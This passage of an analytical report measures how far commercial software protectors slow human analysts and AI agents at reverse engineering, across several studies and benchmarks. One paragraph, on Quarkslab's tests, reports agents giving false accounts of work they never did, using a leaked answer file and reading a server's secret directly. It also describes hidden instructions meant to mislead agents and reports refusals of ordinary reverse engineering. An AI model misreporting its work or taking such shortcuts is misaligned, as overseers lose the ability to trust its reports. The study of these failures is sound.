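| Salwan and colleagues | Under 5 seconds for about 80% | A hash function protected with Tigress |
| Kim and colleagues | 90 to 194 seconds | 3 or 20 instructions |
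| Sudhir and colleagues | 85 minutes for the supposed malware, about 10 hours at most with commercial protectors | One function |

These are mostly hours of computer time. They leave out the work of finding the virtualized function, preparing the program and understanding the result.

How long the tools took to build is much less clear, because researchers usually describe their software but not the hours they spent on it. Rolles reports that his tool has roughly 6,000 lines of code, and Xu and colleagues wrote about 17,500. Either could easily have taken months, but programmers differ too much for line counts to give a reliable estimate of the time. Salwan's public project on VMProtect offers a rough clue. He opened it on 14 February 2022 and made his last change on 11 June, so the public part of his work adapting an existing method to a new protector spanned about four months. It is not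 publicly known how many of those days he worked on it, or how much he had done beforehand.

Suppose a tool takes 2,000 working hours to build, about a year's work for one person, and an analyst then spends one hour on each function. The first function takes 2,001 hours in total, but after 1,000 functions the average is three hours each. If an update to the protector then breaks the tool and the repair takes 100 hours, the update delays an attacker who has the tool by a couple of weeks. An attacker without one still needs about a year to build it.

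## How many hours does protection add for a human analyst?

*ShieldedCode* (Mo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people needed about 17 times as long to understand a function protected with VMProtect as an unprotected one, and about 19 times as long with Themida. This is the most direct measurement of the two products, but parts of it contradict each other. More careful experiments have tested only weaker kinds of protection, which multiplied the time by between 1.2 and almost 9.

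### The ShieldedCode figures

Twelve graduate students in computer security took part, along with three professional reverse engineers who helped validate the results. They worked on 20 functions of varying complexity. For each one, they had to recover the algorithm and write pseudocode (an informal version of a program) that did the same thing as the original.

| Protection | Average time, successes only | Compared with no protection | Success rate |
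|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 minutes | 1 | 100% |
| VMProtect 3.7 | 3.4 hours | 17 times | 67% |
| Themida 3.1 | 3.9 hours | 19 times | 58% |
| ShieldedCode | 14.7 hours | 72 times | 17% |

ShieldedCode is the researchers' own protector, which uses a language model to write the virtualized code.

The participants had a fixed limit of 30 to 45 minutes per function, so they can't have spent an average of 3.4 hours on one. Even 45 minutes is only 3.7 times the 12.3 minutes reported for unprotected code. The hours may be totals over several functions. All 20 functions at 45 minutes each would take 15 hours, which is close to the 14.7 hours for ShieldedCode. But then the 12.3 minutes should also be a total, which would leave less than a minute for each function. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

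The averages also leave out everyone who failed, which makes the protection look weaker than it was. If the people who failed on VMProtect worked as long as those who succeeded, each success took 3.4 ÷ 0.67, or about 5.1 hours of work, which is 25 times the unprotected figure. The same calculation for Themida gives 33 times. The success rates match 8, 7 and 2 people out of 12, so the average of 14.7 hours may come from only two students.

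Mo and colleagues' interest in making ShieldedCode look stronger than VMProtect and Themida gave them no reason to exaggerate how long those two resisted analysis. Another table in the paper is more worrying, because it compares their language model with several others whose scores they "estimated based on their architectural capabilities" instead of measuring. Without the raw data, the ratios of 17 and 19 are only a rough indication.

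### Timing students on weaker protection

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments in which 74 students attacked two Java programs of 1,000 to 1,200 lines, a car-racing game and a chat program. Java is fairly easy to decompile, and the students were given the decompiled code and a debugger.

For each program, the students had to answer two questions and make two changes. In the racing game, they had to find the width of the entrance to the refuelling area and the code that counts laps, then change the game so that the car could cut across the middle of the track and would not use fuel. Each student had two sessions of two hours, one for each program. Either the two programs had different kinds of protection, or only one was protected.

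One kind of protection replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. The other added false branches, where the program seems to choose between two paths but always takes the same one. The condition is hard to work out, and the unused path contains random, faulty code. The first three experiments compared these protections with unprotected code:

| Students | Protection | Minutes per correct answer | Minutes per correct change |
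|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's students | New names | 7.4 → 19.0 (2.6 times) | 11.4 → 14.8 (1.3 times) |
| 22 doctoral students | New names | 4.8 → 12.5 (2.6 times) | 4.5 → 9.9 (2.2 times) |
| 16 master's students | False branches | 4.2 → 5.2 (1.2 times) | 5.6 → 8.6 (1.5 times) |

The increases of 1.2 and 1.3 times could be due to chance. Renaming also led to more failures, but false branches did not. In the first two experiments, students made 48 of 56 changes correctly in unprotected code and 32 of 60 in renamed code.

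The last two experiments compared renaming with adding false branches. In one, 13 undergraduates took an average of 33 minutes to correctly answer a question about renamed code and 18 minutes for code with false branches. Only 2 of their 38 attempts to change the programs succeeded.

Renaming identifiers delayed the students more than adding false branches did, even though renaming doesn't slow the program down and the false branches tripled the length of the code. But renaming adds little protection to a program shipped as a binary, because the compiler usually discards most of the names even when the program is unprotected. False branches are closer to what VMProtect and Themida add, and they raised the average time by only about 20 to 50 per cent. However, the researchers had to use a mild version, because the available tools produced code that decompilers couldn't handle.

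Reading time doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the code. VMProtect turned three instructions into 5,466 in the test by Kim and colleagues, but an analyst won't need 1,822 times as long to understand them. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2017) states that there was no evidence of a significant correlation between measures of a program's complexity and how long attackers are delayed.

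They tested a technique that merges several variables into one. To store 3 and 5 together, the program multiplies 5 by 2³² and adds 3, which gives 21,474,836,483. Dividing by 2³² gives back 5 with a remainder of 3. (Using 1,000 instead of 2³² would give 5,003.) Anyone who searches the code for a variable containing 3 won't find it.

Fifteen students attacked two lottery programs written in C, with about 105 minutes for each. In the easier one they had to find the winning numbers hidden in the code, and in the harder one they had to make the program draw only numbers from 1 to 20. The researchers left one student out of the results because he or she had probably written down the wrong times.

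| Program | Variables | Successes | Average minutes, failures included | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 238 lines | Separate | 6 of 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Easier, 238 lines | Merged | 5 of 7 | 56.4 | 79 |
| Harder, 62 lines plus a hidden server | Separate | 3 of 7 | 30.0 | 70 |
| Harder, 62 lines plus a hidden server | Merged | 1 of 7 | 94.6 | 662 |

The last column divides all the minutes the group spent by its number of successes. By this measure, merging variables multiplied the time per successful attack by 12 in the easier program and by 9.5 in the harder one. Viticchié and colleagues give a factor of about six for both, but their calculation covers only the students who succeeded, and with merged variables only one student succeeded in the harder program.

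Six or seven students per group are too few for a precise estimate. The time limit may also have cut some attempts short, which would make the estimated factor for the harder program too low. The researchers had to choose programs that enough students could break in the time available. Protection that takes a week to defeat would produce no successes in an afternoon, so such experiments can't detect very large factors.

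Once one person cracks a program, everyone can use the crack, so Ceccato and colleagues also recorded the shortest times. In their first experiment, the fastest correct answer to one question about the chat program took 1 minute in unprotected code and 25 minutes in renamed code. Among the doctoral students, the fastest correct answers to the same question took 1 minute and 5 minutes. On three of the eight tasks, the fastest doctoral student working on renamed code beat the fastest one working on unprotected code. Differences in skill can therefore outweigh the effect of a weak protection.

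### What professionals read and what they avoid

Professional attackers have better tools than students and more practice in choosing which code to read. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) analyzed the reports of penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their products. The study was part of Aspire, a European research project that developed new protections.

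Three security companies each supplied a program protected with the project's tools. Depending on the program, the testers had to break the copy protection of a media player, forge a licence key for a licence manager, or log in to a one-time password system without valid credentials. The largest program had almost 340,000 lines of source code.

Each team had 30 days of full-time work. The researchers had asked how much of that time went into each activity, but none of the reports included this, and the testers' employers would not accept video or screen recordings. The number of testers is also confidential. The study therefore doesn't measure how many times longer an attack takes on protected code, but it shows how experienced attackers avoid reading most of it.

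The testers first narrowed the search by looking for text strings, system calls and calls to familiar libraries, which often occur near the code that handles a key or password. They then repeatedly estimated how much work each possible attack would take and chose the easiest. One report described static analysis of the obfuscated libraries as "difficult at best", which the researchers interpreted as a decision to try another approach.

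The analysts usually worked around a protection instead of undoing it. They intercepted code after the program had decrypted it, and they replaced functions that got in their way with harmless versions. Sometimes they ran a protected function inside a small program of their own to study it in isolation. They wrote new tools only when they couldn't find an existing one to adapt, and they often rejected reverse engineering by hand as too much work.

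A protection that would take a day to undo can therefore still work if it looks like it would take a month, since attackers may never try. Ceccato and colleagues later discussed their results with professional reverse engineers and concluded that making a tool produce wrong results delays analysts more than stopping it from working. Analysts who get an incomplete map of a program usually notice and fill in the gaps, but they tend to trust a map that looks complete, even if it is wrong. They may then spend a long time on an attack that can't succeed.

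### A prize for breaking eight small programs

The project also held a public contest. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues compare it with the work of the professionals in *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*. The organizers published eight programs, which had 78 to 209 lines of source code before protection. Each checked whether the user had entered the right key, a random string of 64 characters. The first person to find a program's key won 200 euros.

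One amateur broke five of the eight programs, and nobody broke the other three. These results compare protections more fairly than the dates of game cracks do, because all the programs were small and the prize was the same for each.

According to the organizers' descriptions, all three uncracked programs needed a server. One downloaded part of its code while running. Another used the server to check whether anyone had altered the program. This program also paused for about 11 days after checking each character in the first half of the key, so an attacker who didn't alter it would have had to wait almost a year. The third sent each character of the key to the server, and the server returned only whether it was correct.

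No server appears in the descriptions of the five broken programs. One of the five used virtualization, as VMProtect and Themida do, but its interpreter came from the research project.

The result fits the experience with Denuvo's 14-day tickets, which also have to come from a server, but it is based on one contest with one winner. At 50 euros an hour, 200 euros pays for four hours of work, so a program may have survived only because nobody wanted to spend longer on it.

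The winner did many steps by hand and reused methods that had worked on an earlier program. One of the protections contained a publicly available interpreter, so the winner could look for differences between the interpreter's original source code and the decompiled program. The professionals put much more effort into preparing and automating their tools. That makes sense for a large program, where the same protection appears many times, but it would have wasted time on a program with 78 lines. The hours per function should therefore fall as the amount of protected code grows, but none of these experiments measured this.

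### How rarely researchers time people

*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) examined 571 papers on obfuscation and on ways to analyze or undo it. Only 20 (3.5%) included experiments in which people performed tasks. Of the 360 papers that contributed to obfuscation or its evaluation, at least 340 included no such experiment.

Attackers' responses get even less attention. Only seven of the 571 papers both presented a new technique and tested how an attacker might respond to it. De Sutter and colleagues think researchers could often test small countermeasures with little effort. Such tests matter because attackers look for the easiest route, and a protection that blocks one route may leave another just as easy.

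The survey covers papers published before 2023, so it doesn't include *ShieldedCode*, which has the only timed experiment described here that used commercial protectors. The student experiments used research tools on source code or decompiled code, and the professionals and the contest winner faced protections from the Aspire project. We therefore have the least evidence about working hours for the commercial products that analysts meet most often.

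### A multiplier for one function and for a whole program

A reasonable guess is that protecting a single function with VMProtect or Themida multiplies an analyst's hours by 10 to 30, if the analyst has no tool prepared for that protector. The lower end comes from merged variables, which multiplied the time per success by 9.5 to 12 and are probably a weaker obstacle than an interpreter. The upper end comes from the ShieldedCode ratios after allowing for failures. Both ends are uncertain, and the true figure could well be higher for the strongest settings, which a short experiment can't test.

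This range applies only to small pieces of code. The functions in the ShieldedCode study took about 12 minutes to understand without protection, and the students' programs had at most about 1,200 lines. Vendors virtualize only selected functions, so multiplying the time to analyze a whole commercial program by 10 or 30 would be a mistake.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, each of which takes 12.3 minutes to understand without protection. Reading all of them takes 205 hours. The vendor then virtualizes 20 of them, and each of these now takes 3.4 hours, or 17 times as long. The total rises to 269 hours, which is only 31% more. Even with a multiplier of 30, it would rise by just 58%. (The example leaves out the work of understanding how the functions fit together, which would make the percentages smaller still.)

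The devirtualization tool in the earlier example reduces the work further, from 3.4 hours per function to one. It took 2,000 hours to build, so it would save that much time after about 830 functions. An analyst who already has the tool needs 20 hours for the 20 functions instead of 68, which lowers the multiplier from 17 to about 5.

An attacker who only wants to get past a licence check may have to read mostly virtualized code, so the multiplier applies to most of their work unless they find a bypass. Someone who wants a full account of the program would instead spend most of their time reading the 980 functions the vendor left unprotected.

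## How much have AI agents lowered the cost?

The best AI agents now take about ten minutes to understand small unprotected programs that take skilled analysts about an hour. Protection still stopped many agents in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well on programs with a strong research protector as on unprotected ones. Protection raised GPT-6 Astra's cost by about half.

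### Ten minutes instead of an hour

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison between AI agents and people. It gave nine language models two small, unprotected programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. One program answers commands sent in a custom format, and the other stores encrypted files. Like the people, the agents could read the code in IDA Pro but couldn't run it. Each program had seven facts for the agents to work out, worth one point each.

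The researchers compared the models with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program:

| Analyst | Command program, points of 7 | File program, points of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 averaged 10.5 minutes on the first program and 11.1 on the second. The ten best people took 75 and 47 minutes, so the models were 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast. The gap would probably be larger for an ordinary analyst, because the ten best were chosen partly for their speed. The other six models did much worse. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent barely looked at the program before submitting an invented report.

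Strong agents also fetched large amounts of code and rarely returned to any of it, whereas people kept going back to the same functions. The agents' approach works only while the code fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs in several groups and found that 1.9% to 39.1% of the programs in each group were too long for a window of a million tokens (word fragments), even in decompiled form. Disassembled code takes about twice as many tokens, and a protector that enlarges the code makes the problem worse.

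### Puzzles with their own interpreters

Nishizaka and colleagues also recorded how often the agents solved the hacking-competition puzzles used to time them. With up to three attempts per puzzle, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 15 of the 24 (63%), Codex CLI solved 14 (58%) and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 (79%). Taking away the decompiler made little difference, and Claude Code solved two more puzzles without it.

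Eight of the puzzles hid their logic behind a custom interpreter, as VMProtect does on a much larger scale. Agents solved six by writing their own disassembler or emulator for the invented language. One of the two that no agent solved used a public interpreter for WebAssembly, a standard bytecode, with the instruction numbers scrambled. A few human teams solved it, and they could use the interpreter's published source code to find the new numbering. The agents worked only from the binary and kept assuming the standard numbering.

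Nishizaka and colleagues found four recurring weaknesses in the failed runs. Agents favored patterns common in their training data, treated a tool's output or their own guesses as established facts, lost track of earlier findings in long sessions, and stuck to plans that weren't working. One puzzle used the XTEA cipher but contained constants that resembled those of other ciphers. In several runs, the agent identified the wrong cipher and then tried to explain away the evidence against it.

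Competition puzzles can overstate a model's ability, because people publish the solutions. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from two collections. For one collection, models could sometimes state the secret answer from the puzzle's description, without seeing the program. This rarely happened with the other collection, and the models still solved most of the puzzles they had solved before when the researchers renamed or reworded them, so the models were also doing some real analysis.

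On the hard puzzles, agents usually mapped the program's structure but failed to work out its algorithm or the input it required. A larger budget turned few of these failures into successes. A price per success would therefore be misleading for those models, because some programs stayed unsolved at every budget the researchers tried.

### One password program in twenty versions

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* gives prices for different kinds of obfuscation. In April 2026 the company's researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 22 versions of a small program, one plain and 21 obfuscated with the academic tool Tigress. The program scrambles an eight-character password in four rounds and compares the result with stored values. Two runs hung for technical reasons. The agent solved 8 of the other 20, working only from the code and without running the program.

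| Version | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Solved | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Disguised arithmetic | Solved | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattened, disguised arithmetic | Solved | $1.47 | 8 minutes |
| Virtualized, disguised arithmetic | Solved | $3.85 | 19 minutes |
| Virtualized | Solved | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Virtualized, disguised arithmetic, hidden constants | Failed | about $6 | stopped |
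| Two nested interpreters | Failed | about $6 | stopped |

Flattening cuts a function into pieces and adds a central dispatcher that selects which one runs next. The agent did not fully solve any of the seven most heavily layered versions. A second copy of the model monitored the runs and stopped those that were repeating steps without making progress.

Virtualization multiplied the cost by 14 and the time by 13. Both figures are within the range of 10 to 30 suggested above for human analysts, so the agent made the work much cheaper, but virtualization still multiplied it by a similar factor. However, Elastic ran each version only once, and chance clearly affected the results. Adding disguised arithmetic to the virtualized program should have made it harder, yet that run cost $2 less.

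Elastic Security Labs then repeated the test on six of the solved versions with Tigress's strongest settings, and the agent solved all six again. The virtualized program cost slightly less to solve than before, at $5.07, while the cost for the flattened program with disguised arithmetic rose from $1.47 to $6.60. The researchers attribute the difference to Tigress's handlers, which stay short and easy to read even at the strongest setting, whereas a flattened function grows enormously. VMProtect fills its handlers with junk code, so tests with Tigress probably make virtualization look weaker than it is in commercial products.

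Against two nested interpreters, the agent recovered the outer one's handlers and bytecode but used most of its budget doing so. Salwan and colleagues' conventional tool had already handled two levels of Tigress on a laptop, so an agent with such a tool might have done much better than one starting from scratch.

### Getting the answer without undoing the protection

Quarkslab, a security company that also develops software protection, reported in August 2026 on AI agents that had to recover hidden text from obfuscated programs. It used Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.6 and later with Opus 5, and allowed 80 minutes per attempt. Recovering text from protected code took about 45 minutes on average.

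The agents almost always used the same method. They located the encrypted text and the routine that decrypts it, copied that routine into a script and ran it. If that looked too difficult, they ran part of the program in an emulator, which imitates the processor it was written for. Quarkslab never saw an agent undo a protection with any of the models it tried. The professional testers in the Aspire project also worked around protections whenever they could, so doing this is normal for an attacker. An agent's success at extracting a secret is therefore weak evidence that it understood the program.

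Some agents reported work they had not done. One found a file of answers that the researchers had left in its workspace by mistake, and returned the correct text with a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. Others described a script as an emulator when it only printed the answer. In a separate experiment, an agent had to forge a message that a server would accept. It failed for a while, then noticed that the server was running on the same computer and read the secret directly from there.

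The agents' reports sounded equally confident whether or not the agents had done the work, so the work of checking them has to be counted too. A recovered password is easy to check by typing it in, but an agent's answer about whether a program secretly sends data abroad is harder to verify.

### Large programs and a strong research protector

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder test called SRE-Bench. Experts wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs include games, file compressors, network software and imitation malware. The researchers compiled them into 262 binaries and set six tasks for each. In a game, for example, the agent has to find and trigger six hidden behaviors that never occur in normal play.

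OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model's success rate as 88.0% at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 55.9% and 68.7%. Each rate is the percentage of binaries on which the model completed all six tasks, although the announcement calls it a percentage of tasks.

The announcement doesn't mention that about half of the binaries are protected. Spence and colleagues put 128 of the 262 through a protector they built, and six more contain device software with its own defenses. The protector encrypts a program in small pieces. In its stronger settings, it decrypts each piece only when the program needs it and encrypts it again after use. The key depends on measurements, such as whether a debugger is attached, so attaching one changes the key and the decryption produces garbage. As with Denuvo's tickets, there is no yes-or-no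 check to remove. In four of the eight settings, the key comes from a licence server.

However, the protector virtualizes only its own loader, the code that handles keys and decryption. Once decrypted, the program itself is ordinary machine code. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard page, more broadly describes virtualized code that no longer decompiles into something readable, but the paper's appendix is more specific. SRE-Bench is therefore a demanding test of unpacking and evading checks. It is weaker evidence of how well agents can read a function that VMProtect has translated into bytecode, because VMProtect never restores the original.

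The agents had to read some bytecode, because each network program contains its own small interpreter and one of the six tasks requires devirtualizing it. GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for these programs in 88% to 100% of attempts, depending on the programming language. The interpreters lack the junk and decoys of a commercial product, but the results show that the model can handle an invented language inside a large program.

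OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models on SRE-Bench without the usual safeguards against misuse and without a spending limit:

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | One attempt, unprotected only | One attempt, protected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 46.9% |
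| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

The last column is an average over the protector's eight settings. Protection lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by about 17 percentage points, but GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Mythos 5.1's by only 2. Claude Mythos 5.1 often failed on the unprotected versions too. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies helped design the test and then measured their own models on it. The results are more trustworthy because the programs are private and the grading is automated.

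The figures for four attempts depend on the private grader to check whether any of the four was right. GPT-6 Astra did not reach a complete solution in 126 of its 1,048 attempts, and for 69 binaries it produced both complete and incomplete solutions. An analyst without the grader would have to work out which solution to trust.

For cost, the more useful results come from runs under public conditions, with safeguards on and a limit of 500 steps and six hours:

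| Model | Cost per completed task, unprotected | Cost per completed task, protected | Increase | Tasks completed per protected binary, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 times | 5.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 times | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 times | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7.22 | $66.98 | 9.3 times | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | $11.02 | $138.54 | 12.6 times | 0.11 |

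The costs include failed runs, and those for the weakest models are based on only a few completed tasks. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the effect of protection, because weaker models rely heavily on function and variable names, which had been removed from all the protected binaries but only half of the unprotected ones.

At these rates, completing all six tasks on a protected binary costs about $19 with GPT-6 Astra and $134 with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra averaged $13.50 and 18 minutes across all the binaries the grader could score. Spence and colleagues didn't time people, but an analyst who charges $50 an hour would work only 16 minutes for $13.50, and nobody could work through 17,000 lines in that time.

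OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 88.0%. The 12.5% matches the public conditions, under which GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3% of the binaries with a gradable result, so the gap between the two models is real but a little smaller than in the table.

### Protection designed against agents

Defenders can use the same models. Elastic's researchers had a week to invent obfuscation that would defeat Claude Opus 4.6, and let the model write it. They gave each version to a fresh copy of the model, read how it had succeeded, and had that weakness removed. This produced three methods that stopped it:

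| Method | How it works | The agent's last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 100,000 layers of encryption, each containing part of the key to the next | Failed after 56 minutes and about $10 |
| False bottom | A working encryption tool with the password check hidden inside a familiar library | Failed after 12 minutes and $5.20 |
| Maze | 20 fragments of the check scattered among 3,000 similar functions | Failed after 46 minutes and $8.83 |

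The agent had solved an earlier version of the maze in under 12 minutes for $2.56. It noticed that all 3,000 functions used the same instructions to choose the next function, and extracted every choice with a single search. The new version varied those instructions and led the program through 91 useless functions as well as the 20 real ones.

None of the three methods looks very durable. A computer can undo the layers in about 55 milliseconds, and they stopped the agent only because it wasn't allowed to run the program. Elastic's researchers expect that advantage to be short-lived. They also doubt that the false bottom would stop a skilled person for five minutes, and a newer model may get past it too.

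Attempts to deter or mislead agents with text added to a program have failed. Elastic hid instructions in its programs to make Opus 4.6 stop early or reach a false conclusion, and none worked. Spence and colleagues added polite notices asking AI systems not to reverse-engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 quickly recognized the notices as harmless, and in one case the notice helped the agent find the protected code.

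Misleading evidence works better against agents. In Quarkslab's tests, agents mistook security checks for malware and kept that conclusion, sometimes citing invented evidence. Quarkslab recommends mixing the results of many small checks into the key, so that a program running in an emulator produces a plausible wrong answer instead of crashing. Results that look complete but are wrong also mislead human analysts.

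SRE-Bench partly tests this advice, because its protector also mixes measurements into the key. Under public conditions, that was enough to defeat Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 almost completely, but not GPT-6 Astra. Following the advice today may therefore protect mainly against older models, unless the convincing wrong answers matter more than the hidden checks.

The most striking result in favor of protection comes from a vendor's test of its own product. Bear (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Detection Neutralized*, reports that Thales planted ten security flaws in a small program and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find them, both with and without the protection of Sentinel LDK Envelope Plus. The agent found eight flaws in the unprotected program in 3 minutes and 10 seconds, but none in the protected one in 6 hours and 43 minutes, although Thales gave it a debugger and every other tool it asked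 for. It used 342,000 tokens on the unprotected program and 332 million on the protected one before it recommended stopping.

Thales had an obvious interest in this outcome, and Bear describes only one program and one run of each version. Still, the result is plausible for a model of that generation, given how badly Claude Opus 5 did on SRE-Bench's protected programs. A customer can infer little from it about how well the product would resist GPT-6 Astra.

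### Has an agent defeated VMProtect, Themida or Denuvo?

The research literature doesn't seem to document any case of an AI agent defeating a current version of VMProtect, Themida or Denuvo by itself. It could have happened without being reported, since crackers have little reason to publish their methods.

*OASIF* (2026) comes closest to the commercial products. It tested small open models on understanding code from three of them, before and after special training. The success rate of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 14 billion weights, changed as follows:

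| Protector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Code Virtualizer | 43.5% | 59.4% |
| VMProtect | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| Themida | 8.7% | 14.5% |

These models are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and answering questions about protected code falls far short of cracking a product. But the results show that even a small model can read some of the code VMProtect produces, and that training on such code helps.

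For now, it may be most practical to have a conventional tool devirtualize the code and a language model explain it, as Sudhir and colleagues did with their VMProtect sample. An agent that could build the devirtualization tool would save far more time, because building the tool takes much longer than using it. Agents have already written small tools like this for competition puzzles, but none of these tests measured how long an agent would need to build one for a commercial protector.

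### Companies restrict it, and the law may follow

The AI companies decide who can buy reverse engineering at these prices. Under public conditions, GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of SRE-Bench's 262 binaries, and for none of the 64 games. Most of the missing results were safety refusals. Without safeguards, it completed all six tasks for at least 94% of the games within four attempts.

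OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced security tasks, such as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company plans to loosen the safeguards through a program called Daybreak, which would allow more defensive work, including malware analysis.

In November, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Claude Code had begun refusing to decompile programs for several ordinary users, and that OpenAI had banned or restricted the accounts of others. Many of these users had been modifying devices they owned, for example to remove ads from a television or revive a gadget its maker had abandoned. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that the blocks were mostly accidental, that the company doesn't prohibit reverse engineering and that it was fixing the problem.

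According to Koebler, some users are moving to models they can download and run themselves, which no company can switch off. These models are currently much less capable on protected software. Kimi K3 matched the best people on two small unprotected programs, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another downloadable model, fully solved only 2 of SRE-Bench's 262 binaries. It cost 50 cents per binary, so if models like it improve, the restrictions will matter less.

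The law may also change if reverse engineering stays cheap. US courts have long allowed people to take apart a product they bought to learn how it works. Pamela Samuelson and Suzanne Scotchmer, in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (2002), argued that this makes economic sense partly because the work is slow and expensive, which gives the original maker a head start and keeps competitors from undercutting its price too easily. Copying a computer chip's layout became so much cheaper than designing one that Congress passed a law in 1984 that banned plain copying but still let competitors study a chip to design their own.

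By the same reasoning, software makers could ask for new limits once analyzing a protected program costs $19 instead of taking an expert weeks. But a general ban on cheap reverse engineering would also affect people who analyze malware or repair their own devices. A narrower approach, modeled on the chip law, would restrict what people may do with what they learn but leave them free to study the product. American law already bans one such use, breaking digital locks, whether a person or an AI agent does it. Denuvo's case against voices38 rests on that ban.

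## Could any protector hold forever?

If a program runs without outside help, no protector can hold forever against an attacker with unlimited time. Real attackers have limited time, and cryptographers have designed a form of obfuscation that they can prove secure against such attackers under a few assumptions, but it is far too slow to use. VMProtect, Themida and Denuvo have no such proof.

### A program that contains everything it needs

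A program that runs offline contains every instruction and number it needs to produce its results. However well a protector disguises them, the processor has to use them, and an attacker can watch it do so.

An attacker can even ignore the code and try every input. A function with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 input combinations, and a computer can quickly record the output for each. The resulting table can replace the function and has none of its protection. But with 64 such inputs, the table would have about 18 billion billion rows and take about 585 years to fill at a billion rows per second. There is always an upper limit on the work an attack can require, but it can be too high to matter in practice.

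The argument applies only to what the program does by itself. It doesn't show that an attacker can recover a secret the program doesn't need, such as the one a server uses to make licence tickets.

### Keeping part of the program out of reach

Suppose the photo editor sends each photograph to the vendor's server, which sharpens it and sends it back. The customer's copy then contains no sharpening code, so an attacker can't learn the method by reading that copy. An online licence check protects much less, because the rest of the program is still on the customer's computer.

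The attacker can still send photographs to the server and study the results, which is enough to reconstruct some functions. If a server calculates 3x + 5, anyone who knows that the rule is a straight line can send 0 and 1, get back 5 and 8, and work out the rule. Sharpening is harder to reconstruct, but a competitor might get close. The vendor also has to pay for the server.

Secure hardware is a chip that holds keys or runs code without letting the computer's owner read them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls combining it with cryptography "our most powerful tool for protecting our digital lives". Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Since the customer owns the chip, the protection depends on how hard it is to open the chip or work out its keys from measurements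 such as its power consumption.

### Why ideal obfuscation is impossible

An ideal protector would make a program on the customer's disk as hard to read as one on a distant server. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) proves that no protector can do this for every program.

Their definition of ideal obfuscation, which they call a virtual black box, has three conditions. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original. It may be larger and slower, but only by an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the original's size or running time. And it must reveal only what an attacker could learn from the program's inputs and outputs.

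To make the last condition exact, let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient attacker A who reads O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about P, there must be an efficient simulator S that does almost equally well by only submitting inputs to P and seeing the outputs:

|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S with access to P = yes]| ≤ ε

Here Pr means probability, and ε must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as the program's size n grows. The simulator also receives the size of P as input.

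The proof uses two programs, C and D, that share two secret numbers, say 4821 and 7306. C returns 7306 if its input is 4821 and 0 otherwise. D takes a program as input, runs it on 4821, and returns 1 if the result is 7306 and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only submit inputs has to guess. Each number they give C has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 4821. They can also submit their own programs to D, but each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning 7306 for 4821. If the secrets have 128 binary digits instead of four decimal ones, the chance per try is 1 in 2¹²⁸, so in practice the guesser sees only zeros and can't tell C from a program that always returns 0.

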